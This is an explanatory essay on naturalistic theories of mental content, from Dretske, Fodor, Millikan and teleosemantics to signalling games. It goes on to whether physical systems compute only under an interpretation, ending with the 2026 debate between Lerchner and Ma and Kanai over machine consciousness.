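Smoke in an empty forest means fire, and twelve rings in a stump mean the tree lived for twelve years. Grice called this natural meaning. It needs no interpreter, since there is a fire whether or not anyone infers one. But it also can't be false, because if there was no fire, the smoke didn't mean fire. Thoughts can be false, so a causal theory of thought needs more than natural meaning.

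Causal theorists usually assume that people think with inner symbols, such as the firing of certain neurons. Philosophers write HORSE for the symbol you use to think about horses. On the simplest theory, a symbol means whatever reliably causes it. Suppose you see a cow on a dark night and think it is a horse. Cows on dark nights are then among the causes of HORSE, so HORSE means "horse or cow on a dark night", and your thought was true. Every apparent mistake adds its cause to the meaning, so nobody is ever wrong. Jerry Fodor made this famous as the disjunction problem (a disjunction is a list joined by "or"). *Covariance II*, a chapter by Robert Cummins, pairs it with the opposite problem that not all cats cause CAT, since you don't notice most of the cats you pass.

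DOG also has unwanted causes that aren't mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" makes people think of dogs, and that a dose of LSD might too. Whenever a dog causes DOG, so does the pattern of light on the retina, which leaves the question of why DOG means the animal and not the pattern.

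Fred Dretske started from a strict notion of information. A state carries the information that something is so if, in the circumstances, the probability that it is so given the state is 1. A ringing doorbell carries the information that someone is at the door, but it would not if people made doorbells out of nuts and squirrels began to press them. To allow for error, Dretske proposed that a symbol gets its meaning while its owner is learning to use it. A child learns to use the symbol DOG only in the presence of dogs. If a fox later triggers DOG, the child has made a mistake.

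Fodor objected that a fox would have triggered DOG just as well on the last day of training, so the training doesn't establish that the child learned to recognise dogs rather than dogs-or-foxes. Appealing to the fact that the teacher had dogs in mind would make the theory depend on the teacher's thoughts, and the teacher would then be an interpreter.

Others say that a symbol means whatever causes it under normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. This excludes the cow on a dark night but not the retina. It also faces Boghossian's objection to ideal conditions for "plus", that nobody can list such conditions without mentioning meaning. In *Naturalizing Content*, he concludes that information is unlikely to provide a theory of meaning in purely natural terms.

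Robert Rupert's theory replaces ideal conditions with a count of what has actually happened. It covers only natural kinds, such as species and chemical substances. Suppose a symbol occurs on four of your six encounters with one kind of animal, all three with a second, and one of four with a third. On this theory, the symbol means the second kind, which causes it most reliably, even though the first has caused it more often. The theory gives a definite answer without an interpreter, but the answer is sometimes strange. A city child may think of pigs more reliably on hearing "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" than on seeing a pig. If questions count as a natural kind, the child's symbol PIG could mean the question.

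### Why cows depend on horses

Fodor's own solution relies on a difference between the two causes. Cows on dark nights cause HORSE only because horses do. If horses no longer caused HORSE, you wouldn't mistake a cow for one. But if cows stopped causing HORSE, perhaps because you bought a torch, horses would still cause it. This is asymmetric dependence, and in Fodor's theory HORSE means horse if:

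1. it is a law that horses cause HORSE;
2. anything else that causes HORSE does so only because horses do, and horses don't depend on it in the same way;
3. this dependence holds at the present moment and isn't just a fact about the past.

The third condition excludes cases like Pavlov's dog. A bell makes the dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivation isn't a thought about food.

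The theory correctly classifies the cow, the fox and the question about Fido, but it has more trouble with electrodes. An electrode in the right place would trigger HORSE whether or not horses did, which violates the second condition, and the same is true of almost any event in the brain. The theory also has trouble with look-alikes. Jade can be either of two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which people once couldn't tell apart. For someone who can't tell them apart, anything that stopped jadeite from causing JADE would also stop nephrite, and vice versa. The dependence is symmetrical, so JADE can't mean either mineral. It can't mean jade in general either, since the link from jade to the symbol also depends on the links from the two minerals.

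The most serious objection is about why the dependence exists. HORSE is an event in the brain, and cows might cause such an event in many ways that have nothing to do with horses. The natural explanation, that you take the cow for a horse and HORSE is your symbol for horses, assumes the meaning that Fodor needs the dependence to explain. Without another explanation, asymmetric dependence looks more like a result of a symbol's meaning than its source.

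### What a signal is for

Teleosemantics uses biological function to explain how a representation can be wrong. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive and so explains why we have hearts. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, though nobody needs to have intended it, and a heart that can't pump still has that function. If representing something is also a function, a representation can fail to perform it, just as a heart can fail to pump.

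Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, illustrates his account of meaning with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. The monkeys run into trees when they hear one call, look up when they hear another and look down when they hear a third. These responses are appropriate to leopards, eagles and snakes respectively, and Papineau holds that the calls mean that these predators are near. More generally, suppose that a consumer of a signal *R* responds with behaviour *B*, and that the consumer's function is to achieve an end *E*. Then *R* means that *C*, where *C* is the condition that ensures that *B* leads to *E*. Looking up saves a monkey's life if an eagle is coming, so the second call means that an eagle is coming.

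This is so even if nearly all eagle calls are false alarms. A monkey loses very little by looking up at a cloud but may die if it fails to look up at an eagle, so selection can favour monkeys that call on slight evidence. On the simplest causal theory, a call that clouds usually cause would mean clouds. For Papineau it still means eagles, because the calls benefited monkeys only when there was an eagle. He compares the calls to sperm, which have the function of fertilising an egg although nearly all of them die without doing so.

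The same account applies inside an animal. If the monkey's visual system produces a state that its motor system uses to prepare the body for an eagle, the state represents an eagle.

Dretske also turned to functions, but noticed a difficulty. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets, which pull them towards magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen. Oxygen is deadly to them. If someone holds a bar magnet above the bacteria, they swim up and die. This apparent mistake is a real one only if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is less oxygen. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they did so perfectly.

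Ruth Millikan answers by looking at the signal's consumers, which here are the mechanisms that steer by the magnets. Those mechanisms keep the bacterium alive only if the magnets point towards less oxygen, whether or not that direction is north. In her theory, a signal means whatever had to be true for its consumers to do their job on the past occasions that explain why those consumers exist.

### The frog and the dark speck

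A frog darts out its tongue at anything small and dark that moves past its eyes. In the wild this is usually an insect. What does the state of the frog's visual system mean? Each of three common answers gives a different verdict on when the frog is mistaken:

| What the frog snaps at | If the state means "fly" | If it means "food" | If it means "small, dark, moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
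| An edible beetle | Mistaken | Correct | Correct |
| A rolling lead pellet | Mistaken | Mistaken | Correct |
| An experimenter's hand | Mistaken | Mistaken | Mistaken |

A healthy frog wouldn't snap at a hand, but frogs with damage to a part of the brain called the thalamus do.

Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine whether the frog's detector represents flies or small, dark, moving things. If all the small, dark, moving things around the frog's ancestors were flies, snapping at one was exactly as useful as snapping at the other. We can describe the detector either way, and if its content depends on the description we choose, that content isn't a natural fact.

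The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains the usual reply, which is that selection depends on causes. Hearts always pumped and thumped together, but only the pumping helped them spread. This doesn't settle the frog's case, because both properties of its prey helped. The frog's ancestors caught their prey because it was small, dark and moving, and they survived because it was nutritious.

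Millikan holds that the frog's perceptual state represents food, because snapping helped frogs survive only when they snapped at something edible. Karen Neander argues that it represents a small, dark, moving thing. On her account, a perceptual system has the function of responding to certain causes, and the frog's eyes never responded to nutritional value, so selection can't have favoured them for doing so. She also argues that the state represents the object rather than the pattern of light on the retina, because the system responds to the object by responding to the light, and not the other way round.

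Paul Pietroski invented the kimu to test such theories. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state, B, that occurs when they see red. They enjoy seeing red, so they climb a hill every morning to look at the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. Millikan accepts that on her theory B means something like "fewer snorf this way". But some kimu may never have seen a snorf, and would happily run into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag. On Neander's theory, B means red.

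Neander has the better account of the kimu, but a theory restricted to what the senses respond to is incomplete, because people also think about properties they can't see. Other philosophers don't think the frog's state has such a precise content. Nicholas Agar suggests "small, dark, moving food". Dennett sees no problem in leaving the matter open, and Papineau thinks content is indeterminate in animals that don't have separate beliefs and desires. If they are right, it doesn't follow that the state means food to one zoologist and flies to another, because both would be adding detail that the state doesn't have.

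It would be more worrying if human thoughts were just as indeterminate. In a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan says that theories based on information or function can't determine whether a thought is about cows or one of Quine's alternatives, such as cow stages.

Teleosemantics also has trouble explaining sophisticated thoughts, which is the most serious objection to it according to the encyclopedia. Unicorns don't exist, so detecting them couldn't have helped anyone's ancestors, and quarks are everywhere, so responding to their presence couldn't have helped one animal more than another. One reply is that people build complex concepts from simple ones, such as UNICORN from HORSE and HORN. Another is that learning can give a new state a function. Millikan's analogy is an octopus that changes its skin to match the seabed. The pattern may be one that no octopus has ever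 had, but its function is still to hide the octopus, because the mechanism that produces it evolved to do that. Nobody has yet extended this in detail to thoughts about democracy or quarks. The encyclopedia notes that other natural theories of content have the same gap.

### Swampman

In a 1986 lecture, Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him, Swampman. In the passage, which the blog post *Retraction Watch* quotes, Swampman goes home, greets Davidson's friends in English and seems to write articles on radical interpretation, and nobody notices anything odd. Davidson concluded that Swampman has no thoughts and means nothing by the sounds it makes. It can't mean what he does by "house", because it never learned the word.

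Teleosemantics also implies that Swampman's states mean no more than the ripples that the wind left in the shape of "Hi", but for a different reason. Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so no part of its brain has a function.

Many people find this hard to believe. Swampman would dodge a falling branch and complain about the weather, and we could predict these actions by attributing beliefs to it. If beliefs are patterns in behaviour, as Dennett holds, Swampman has them as soon as it starts to act this way.

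Dretske tried to weaken the intuition with another accident. A storm in a junkyard assembles an exact replica of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle of the fuel gauge doesn't move. Nobody designed the gauge to do anything, so it isn't failing to do anything, even though we might call it broken. If our first reaction is wrong about the gauge, it may be wrong about Swampman too.

Millikan and Neander reply that intuitions about imaginary cases can't settle what thoughts are. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but wasn't H₂O wouldn't be water, even if everyone called it that. In the same way, the hidden nature of thought might turn out to lie in its history. Biologists already classify some things by their history. For example, a puppy is your dog's offspring only if it descends from your dog, however much it resembles one that does.

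Consciousness makes this reply harder to accept. If Swampman's brain is just like Davidson's, Swampman plausibly has the same experiences. If it has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to Swampman that something red is in front of it, and this seeming is already about something. Dretske avoids the problem by denying that Swampman is conscious. Someone who can't accept that has to explain how things could seem a certain way to a creature whose states have no content. A theory that counts learning as a kind of selection makes the conclusion easier to accept, because Swampman could acquire thoughts as it learned.

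### Signals without understanding

Teleosemantics assumes that producers and consumers of signals have adapted to each other. David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) provided the signalling game, a simple model for studying how that happens. A sender observes which of several states the world is in and sends a signal. A receiver observes only the signal and chooses an act. In each state, one act benefits them both.

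Suppose the states are "leopard" and "eagle", both equally likely. The signals are two calls, A and B, and the acts are climbing a tree and looking up. The sender and receiver can succeed every time in two ways. The sender can use A for leopards and B for eagles while the receiver climbs on A and looks up on B, or they can swap the calls. Lewis called these signalling systems. Nothing about the sounds favours either system, so the meanings are arbitrary.

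Lewis's players choose their strategies by reasoning about what the other will do, so they already have contentful thoughts. The American philosopher Brian Skyrms showed that players don't need such thoughts. In his model, the sender has an urn for each state, holding one ball marked A and one marked B. The receiver has an urn for each call, holding one ball marked "climb" and one marked "look up". On each turn, the sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and makes the call marked on it. The receiver then draws a ball from the urn for that call and takes the action marked on it. Both put their balls back, and if they succeeded, each adds another ball of the same kind to the urn they drew from.

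At first they succeed half the time. Suppose there is a leopard on the first turn, the sender draws A and the receiver draws "climb". The next time there is a leopard, the sender will use A with probability 2/3, and a receiver who hears A will climb with probability 2/3. If the sender uses B, the receiver still climbs half the time, so the chance of success when there is a leopard is now 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, or about 0.61. In 2009, Raffaele Argiento, Skyrms and two colleagues proved that in this game the process leads to a signalling system with probability 1. Natural selection gives a similar result. If strategies spread in proportion to their success, almost every starting population evolves a signalling system.

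This is not true of all signalling games. If 90 per cent of the predators are leopards, a receiver who always climbs succeeds 90 per cent of the time without listening. If most receivers do this, the senders' calls hardly matter, and if the calls don't depend on the predator, receivers gain nothing by listening. The philosopher Simon Huttegger proved that some populations get stuck this way. A small amount of random mutation can free them if the states' probabilities aren't too unequal.

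With three states, signalling can stop improving even if all the states are equally likely. Suppose senders use call A for both leopards and eagles, and use B and C interchangeably for snakes. Receivers who hear A climb half the time and look up half the time, and those who hear B or C look down. They respond correctly to every snake and to half the leopards and eagles, so they succeed two thirds of the time. They would do better if B were reserved for eagles. But a sender who makes this change alone causes receivers to look down for eagles, and a receiver who alone looks up on hearing B will miss some snakes. Huttegger and Christina Pawlowitsch independently proved that selection leads some populations to imperfect systems like this one and keeps them there.

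Skyrms measures a signal's information by how much it changes the probabilities of the states. Suppose a call raises the probability of a leopard from 0.5 to 0.9, and so lowers that of an eagle from 0.5 to 0.1. For each state, we take the logarithm to base 2 of the new probability divided by the old one, and then average the results, weighting them by the new probabilities:

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits.

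A call that made a leopard certain would carry 1 bit. A call that favours leopards and one that favours eagles equally strongly can both carry 0.53 bits, so we can't tell what a call is about from the amount of information alone. For Skyrms, the content is the whole list of changes in the probabilities, which for the first of these calls go up for leopards and down for eagles. Isaac (2018) also derives a kind of content from measures of information, but intends it for natural signs such as smoke.

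The list describes frequencies, which don't depend on how anyone interprets the call. It also doesn't separate true calls from false ones. If monkeys often give the eagle call for clouds, the call raises the probability of clouds as well as eagles, and the list doesn't show that the calls for clouds are mistakes. We can call them mistakes only if we add what the call is for, as Papineau does. Even then, in a game this simple, "There is a leopard" and "Climb a tree" describe the leopard call equally well.

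In Grice's theory, signals get their meaning from thoughts. Signalling games reverse this order and apply even to creatures with no thoughts. Rorot (2025) argues that "communication" has a single core meaning, involving a sender, a receiver and a signal, whether biologists apply the word to cells, tissues or whole organisms.

### Experience that is about something by itself

Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that the theories of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan have trouble allowing for experiences that are always mistaken in the same way. Experiences of colour may be an example. Objects reflect light in various ways, but they may not have the property that a tomato seems to have when you look at it. If they don't, there are no colours, and experiences of colour are always mistaken. But if an experience of red represents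 whatever it regularly responds to, it represents a way of reflecting light and is usually right, and whether colours exist shouldn't follow from a theory of meaning.

Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued in 2002 for the theory of phenomenal intentionality, which holds that an experience is about something because of what it is like to have it. Suppose you look at a red apple, and someone else, who may be hallucinating, has an experience exactly like yours. It seems to each of you that there is a red apple in front of you, which can be true or false. So you share a content just by having the same experience. Horgan and Tienson add that what an experience is like depends only on what happens inside the person. Light from the apple helps cause the experience but isn't part of it. They conclude that some content doesn't depend on any connection with the outside world.

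If they are right, Swampman has thoughts from its first moment, and the regress of interpreters ends at experience, which a person has to have but doesn't have to interpret.

Dretske and Michael Tye think that what an experience is like depends on what it represents, which in turn depends on the environment, so they reject the claim that experience depends only on what is inside the person. Papineau objects that states with the same conscious properties could have represented something else, or nothing. This is hard to believe of the experience of the apple, since it isn't clear what an experience just like that one would be if it didn't represent something red and round.

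The claim that experience fixes content is easier to doubt for abstract thought. A Mersenne prime is a prime that is one less than a power of 2, such as 7 or 31. Horgan and Tienson hold that there is something it is like to believe that there are more than ten Mersenne primes, and that this differs from what it is like to hope to find another. But when you think about Mersenne primes, you may notice only some words and perhaps a few digits. Someone else could think the same thing with different words and images, or have the same words and images while misunderstanding "Mersenne". For experience to fix the content, there would have to be a further experience of grasping the meaning, and some people can't find one.

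Unconscious thoughts are a problem too. You believe that Paris is in France even in dreamless sleep, when you aren't experiencing anything. One could say that this belief gets its content from the conscious thought you would have if someone asked. Adam Pautz, who raised the objection about Sally's twin, instead suggests combining experience with interpretation. On his view, experience has its content by its own nature, and a person's beliefs are those that make the most sense of what they do, given their experiences. Uriah Kriegel proposes that unconscious states have content because an ideal interpreter would attribute it to them. On both Pautz's and Kriegel's proposals, experience needs no interpretation, but much of the rest of the mind needs one, or at least needs a best interpretation to exist.

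### Whether a mechanism can be an interpreter

Papineau thinks his theory preserves the intuitive idea that what a representation means depends on how it is interpreted. He writes that interpretation becomes "a matter of acting, not thinking further thoughts". A monkey interprets the call as meaning an eagle by looking up. It doesn't need a thought about the call, so there is no regress.

Whether Millikan has shown that meaning doesn't require an interpreter depends partly on how we use the word "interpret". If only something with a mind can interpret, the beavers that dive when they hear a tail splash use the signal without interpreting it, so meaning doesn't require an interpreter. Either way, the splash means danger only because beavers respond to it, and it would mean nothing if no animal ever had. But no individual beaver decides what the splash means. If a brain defect makes one surface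 when it hears a splash, the splash still means danger and the beaver is wrong. A wolf may learn that splashes lead to beavers. The splash is then useful to the wolf as a natural sign, as smoke is to a firefighter, but it doesn't mean that food is near, because it didn't evolve to guide wolves.

Haig and Dennett (2017), in *Haig's 'strange inversion of reasoning' (Dennett) and Making sense*, present a view closer to interpreter relativism. David Haig, an evolutionary biologist, defines an interpreter as "a mechanism that uses information in choice". Before an input arrives, both the input and the mechanism's response are uncertain. Observing the input removes the first uncertainty, and choosing an act removes the second. Haig calls the response the meaning of the information for that interpreter. The same information can mean different things to different interpreters, and we don't have to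 decide which is the real one. Haig (2026), in *From Darwin to Derrida*, applies this account to interpreters ranging from single RNA molecules near the origin of life to human readers.

One of Haig's examples of an interpreter is the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins by following a strand of messenger RNA. For the ribosome, the meaning of the strand is a protein. A reviewer in American Scientist finds this puzzling and asks what the ribosome interprets if the strand had no meaning beforehand. And if the result is another text, it seems to need an interpretation of its own.

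Haig can answer the second question as Papineau does. The ribosome builds the protein whether or not anything interprets the protein, so the regress doesn't start. The first question is harder, because if the meaning is whatever response the mechanism gives, a ribosome that inserts the wrong building block hasn't misread the strand. Interpreter relativism had the same trouble with the label on the bottle. To call the wrong building block an error, Haig would have to say what the ribosome evolved to build, and the meaning would no longer be just the response.

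Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment, has proposed a version of teleosemantics that isn't limited to biology. On his account, a symbol means what something has optimised it to reflect accurately. A map and a city each carry information about the other, but the map is about the city because the mapmaker changes the map to fit the city. Someone who falsely says "I am very wealthy" chooses the words for their effect and not for their accuracy, so their meaning doesn't come from the liar. It comes from the community of English speakers, which works to keep words accurate, for example by correcting mistakes and discouraging lies. Communities can differ over what a word means, as scientists and other people do over "theory", so Demski holds that we have to specify whose optimisation we mean.

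To say what counts as optimisation, Demski brings in an observer. Suppose that Bob has looked at a coin and Alice hasn't. Alice thinks heads has a probability of 0.5, but if she learned Bob's probability she would adopt it. In symbols,

P_Alice(heads | Bob's probability for heads is *p*) = *p*.

Demski says that Alice then endorses Bob's belief, and so treats one of Bob's states as a belief about the coin. Similarly, she sees Bob as pursuing a goal if she would copy his choices when pursuing that goal herself. But if Alice has seen the coin and Bob is guessing, she has no reason to adopt his probability, though he still has a belief about the coin. Demski therefore judges Bob from the standpoint of observers who know less. Bob then counts as having a belief, but the account now refers to what some observer would accept, much as theories of an ideal interpreter do.

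If Fodor or Horgan and Tienson are right, a thought can have its content without any consumer, so some meaning requires no interpreter, not even a mindless one. On Millikan and Papineau's view, a signal does need something that uses it, but its meaning depends on what the use is for, so a monkey that looks down when it hears the eagle call has made a mistake and may be killed as a result.

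## Whether a physical system computes only under an interpretation

So far we have assumed that a computer's memory can hold the digits 01001000, and asked only whether they mean "H" or 72. But the memory physically contains voltages, and engineers usually count a high voltage as 1 and a low voltage as 0. If we swapped these labels, the same memory would hold 10110111, or 183, which isn't an ASCII code. Someone who thinks that nothing has a meaning in itself can therefore go further and claim that a machine computes only if someone interprets it as computing. The interpreter here is an actual person, who decides which voltages count as 0 and which as 1.

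Computational functionalism holds that having a mind consists in performing the right computations. If a physical system computes only when a mind interprets it as computing, this theory gets the order of explanation backwards.

### One gate, two functions

A logic gate is a small circuit whose output voltage depends on its input voltages. Suppose a gate's output is high when both inputs are high, and low otherwise. The last two columns of the table give the gate's truth table under each labelling.

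| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high is 1 and low is 0 | If low is 1 and high is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| Low, high | Low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| High, low | Low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| High, high | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

A gate whose output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high computes AND if high represents 1. If low represents 1, the same gate computes OR, because its output is 1 when at least one input is 1.

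An implementation map assigns computational states, such as 0 and 1, to the physical states of a device. Curtis-Trudel's *Computation in Context* divides this assignment into two steps. First we group the physical states, for example by counting every voltage close to 5 volts as high and every voltage close to 0 as low. Then we give each group a value.

On the simplest theory, a device implements a computation if there is a map under which its physical changes mirror the computation's rules. For example, a gate might output a high voltage only when both its inputs are high. If we label high as 1 and low as 0, then the inputs high and low become 1 and 0, for which AND gives 0. The gate outputs a low voltage for those inputs, which we also label 0. The map passes if the two results match for every pair of inputs. This labelling passes for AND, and the same gate implements OR if we swap the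 labels.

### A wall that runs a word processor

John Searle argued in 1980 that syntax, the handling of symbols by their shape alone, is not enough for meaning. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) added that a system's physical properties are not enough to give it syntax. In his view, something is a 0 or a 1 only relative to an observer who treats it as one.

Searle's argument starts with the fact that people can make computers out of almost anything, including cogs, water pipes and, according to one cognitive scientist, trained pigeons. A computer only needs states that we can treat as 0s and 1s, whereas a carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect. If that is all it takes, Searle says, then the wall behind him is running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. A big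 enough wall would run every program, including any that a brain runs.

Searle concedes that a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, for instance by requiring causal relations between the program's states, but he doesn't think this would affect his main point. We might find a natural object shaped like a chair, but it would function as a chair only for someone who used or regarded it as one. Similarly, we might find a pattern in a brain that matches a program, but calling it a computation adds an interpretation. A laptop's user supplies that interpretation, whereas in a brain only a homunculus could.

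Many cognitive scientists think they can get rid of the homunculus by breaking its task into simpler ones. A machine might multiply 6 by 8 through repeated addition, and add through simple operations on binary digits. At the lowest level there are only switches, which need no intelligence. Searle replies that someone still has to treat the positions of the switches as 0s and 1s.

The comparison with chairs helps Searle less than it seems to. Whether a flat rock is a chair may depend on whether anyone sits on it, but whether it can hold a person's weight doesn't. Our gate's output goes high only if both inputs do, and that doesn't depend on how anyone uses the gate either. Searle needs to show that computing is like being a chair rather than like being able to hold a person's weight.

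### A rock from 12:00 to 12:07

Searle's wall example is only a suggestion, because he doesn't identify the pattern in the wall's molecules. Putnam gave a proof of a similar claim in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), and Chalmers's *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) sets it out in detail. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a finite number of states and rules about which state follows which. Putnam starts with automata that have no inputs, and his example alternates between two states, A and B.

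1. Take an ordinary object, such as a rock, from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings constantly affect it, so Putnam argues that it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice.
2. Divide the time into seven minutes. Let *s*₁ be the collection of all the states the rock passes through in the first minute, *s*₂ those in the second, and so on. No state belongs to two collections.
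3. Say that the rock is in state *a* whenever its state belongs to *s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ or *s*₇, and in state *b* whenever it belongs to *s*₂, *s*₄ or *s*₆.
4. Map *a* to A and *b* to B. The rock then goes through ABABABA, just as the automaton does.

The same method works for any other automaton without inputs. If we map *s*₁, *s*₄ and *s*₇ to red, *s*₂ and *s*₅ to green, and *s*₃ and *s*₆ to amber, the rock implements a traffic light during the same seven minutes. If implementing the right automaton were enough to have a mind, the rock would have one. Putnam therefore concluded that computational functionalism, a view he had pioneered, could not be the right theory of the mind.

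Putnam's map is like Hobbs's rulebook for reading *Paradise Lost* as *Hamlet*. To construct the map, we must already know what the traffic light does in each minute, and the rock supplies only different states.

### Transitions that did not happen

Chalmers replies that going through the right sequence of states is not enough. A system implements the traffic light only if any state that maps to green would lead to one that maps to amber, however the system had got there. Putnam's rock fails this test in two ways. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock would have been in different states from then on, and Putnam's map gives us no reason to expect them to be the right ones. The automaton may also have rules for situations that didn't arise. Suppose the traffic light has a fault state that always changes to red. No state of the rock maps to the fault, so nothing about the rock corresponds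 to this rule.

Putnam has matched only a trace, the series of states in one run. Chalmers points out that a videotape of his life might go through the same sequence of states as he does, but it wouldn't be a thinking thing.

Chalmers then shows how to repair Putnam's proof. Suppose the rock contains a clock, a part that goes reliably through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, a part that stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, we map successive clock states to red, green, amber and so on. With the dial at 2, we map the first clock state to the fault, the second to red, and so on. All the rules now hold, including those for situations that never arise. Most objects probably have parts like these, since a mark on a rock can serve as a dial. Chalmers therefore accepts a slightly weaker version of Putnam's result, but unlike Putnam he concludes that an automaton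 without inputs, which can only follow a fixed path, is much too simple a structure to describe a mind.

Suppose we add a button for pedestrians. The system must now be able to respond correctly to a press in every state, even if nobody ever presses the button. A clock and a dial can't do this, because they run the same way whatever anyone does. But a system that records all its inputs raises a new difficulty, because we can work out from each possible record which state the automaton would be in, and map the record to that state.

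Chalmers describes two machines that output zero whatever number they receive. The first does nothing else, while the second first works out whether the number is prime. If we give the first machine a dial and a record of its inputs, it also implements the second machine's computation, although it never does any arithmetic. To avoid this, Chalmers requires a computation's states to have parts, like the squares of a chessboard. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system and change as the rules require, given the values of the other parts. Very few systems are organised in the right way to implement a complex automaton of this kind.

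Mark Bishop, a British cognitive scientist, defends a more modest claim than Putnam's. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) argues that over a limited period every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a given program. Chalmers can agree, because his complaint was that a trace is not enough. They disagree about whether transitions that never happen could matter to a mind. Chalmers mentions a case from the philosopher Tim Maudlin, in which someone blocks a connection in an idle part of a machine. It is hard to believe that this could end an experience, since it changes what the machine would have done but not what it does.

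This is a serious difficulty for the view that experience consists in computing, but it gives us no reason to doubt that systems compute. A device that displays 125 whatever you type isn't adding when you enter 68 + 57, because it would have answered most other sums wrongly.

### How much the labels leave open

Our gate passes Chalmers's test because it would give the right output for every pair of inputs, including pairs it never receives. But it passes as both an AND gate and an OR gate, so the test doesn't settle which function it computes.

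The choice of functions is still narrow. There are sixteen functions from two binary inputs to one binary output. Even if we could choose separately for each of the gate's three wires whether high is 0 or 1, the eight possible labellings would give only eight of these functions. "Exclusive or", which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, is not among them. It gives 1 for two pairs of inputs and 0 for the other two, whereas the gate's output is high for one pair and low for the other three, and relabelling can't change that three-to-one split.

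Suppose a circuit adds two eight-digit binary numbers and subtracts 256 if the result is more than 255. If we swap the labels 0 and 1 throughout, each number *n* becomes 255 − *n*, and the circuit computes the sum plus 1. Someone who uses the swapped labels and enters 4 and 5 will get 10. Under the original labels, they entered 251 and 250 and got 245. Whether we say the circuit computes the sum or the sum plus 1 is arbitrary, but saying that it multiplies is wrong under both labellings.

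Differences in grouping are harder to dismiss than differences in labels. Imagine a device with three voltage levels, whose output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If we count only high as 1, it computes AND. If we count medium as 1 too, it computes OR. Both groupings count higher voltages as 1s, and Chalmers's conditionals hold for both. In *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, Shagrir asks whether any theory of implementation can avoid the result that one system implements several automata at once. He has argued elsewhere that such cases undermine the thesis that implementing the right automaton is sufficient for a mind. If two automata were each sufficient for a different mind, a system that implemented both would have two minds.

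### The mapmaker

Alexander Lerchner, who works at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, revived Searle's argument in March 2026. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues that no machine could be conscious because of the program it runs:

1. At the scale of brains and computer chips, physical processes are continuous. They don't come divided into symbols.
2. Computation requires a finite set of symbols.
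3. So something has to divide the continuous process up, by treating a whole range of physical states as one symbol.
4. Only an agent that has experiences can do this. Lerchner calls this agent the mapmaker.
5. Computation therefore presupposes experience, and can't be what produces it.

Lerchner accepts that a transistor settles at a high or a low voltage on its own, which might be raised as an objection to the third step. He calls this discretization and distinguishes it from alphabetization, which requires a mapmaker to assign the stable states to symbols. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real event in the circuit, but it makes no difference to the computation if the mapmaker counts both voltages as the same symbol. He adds that one series of voltages could represent a melody, the same melody backwards or a list of share prices.

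The fourth step depends on a theory of concepts. Lerchner thinks a person gets the concept of red by experiencing many red things and extracting what they have in common. An algorithm might sort pictures into the same groups, but without the experience of red, its group of red pictures would be only a dense region in a space of numbers. Functionalists think physical processes give rise to computation, which gives rise to experience. Lerchner's order is physics, experience, concepts, then computation. The mapmaker is the whole living organism, so it isn't a homunculus. Like Horgan and Tienson, Lerchner ends the series of interpreters at experience.

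If Lerchner is right, a larger model, a better algorithm or a robot body could not make a computer conscious. A robot's sensors turn light or heat into voltages, a converter that people have calibrated turns the voltages into numbers, and the program deals only with the numbers. Lerchner compares the robot to a weather model that receives live data from instruments but is still not an atmosphere. He leaves open that an artificial system could be conscious, but only because of its physical constitution, never because of its algorithm. He infers that highly capable AI would be a tool without experiences, to which we would owe nothing, and that we can know this without a complete theory of consciousness.

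### Relabelling and intervening

The philosopher Shuqin Ma and the neuroscientist Ryota Kanai replied in June with *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026). They accept that labels such as 0 and 1 depend on an observer, but deny that everything else about a computation does. Scientists also have to choose a system's boundaries, its variables and the interventions they will consider, but unlike labels, these choices can be wrong. Calling the high voltage 0 doesn't change any prediction about the gate. But someone who describes the gate as if only its first input mattered will predict that changing the second makes no difference, and a simple experiment will refute them. Lerchner regards both kinds of choice as a mapmaker imposing an alphabet, but Ma and Kanai think this confuses renaming a variable with changing its value.

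Ma and Kanai propose two conditions for any computational property that could matter to consciousness. The property must stay the same when we relabel the system's states, and it must consist in how the system's parts affect each other and would respond to interventions. The second condition rules out recordings and look-up tables like Block's conversation machine. They don't say that meeting both conditions makes a system conscious.

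The first condition excludes "computes AND", because that property does not survive relabelling. Under any labelling, the gate's output has one value for a single pair of inputs and the other value for the remaining three. So Ma and Kanai keep an observer-independent structure, but it isn't quite what an engineer means by a computation. They acknowledge that readers who reserve the word "computation" for symbols with an external interpretation may see their account as a different theory.

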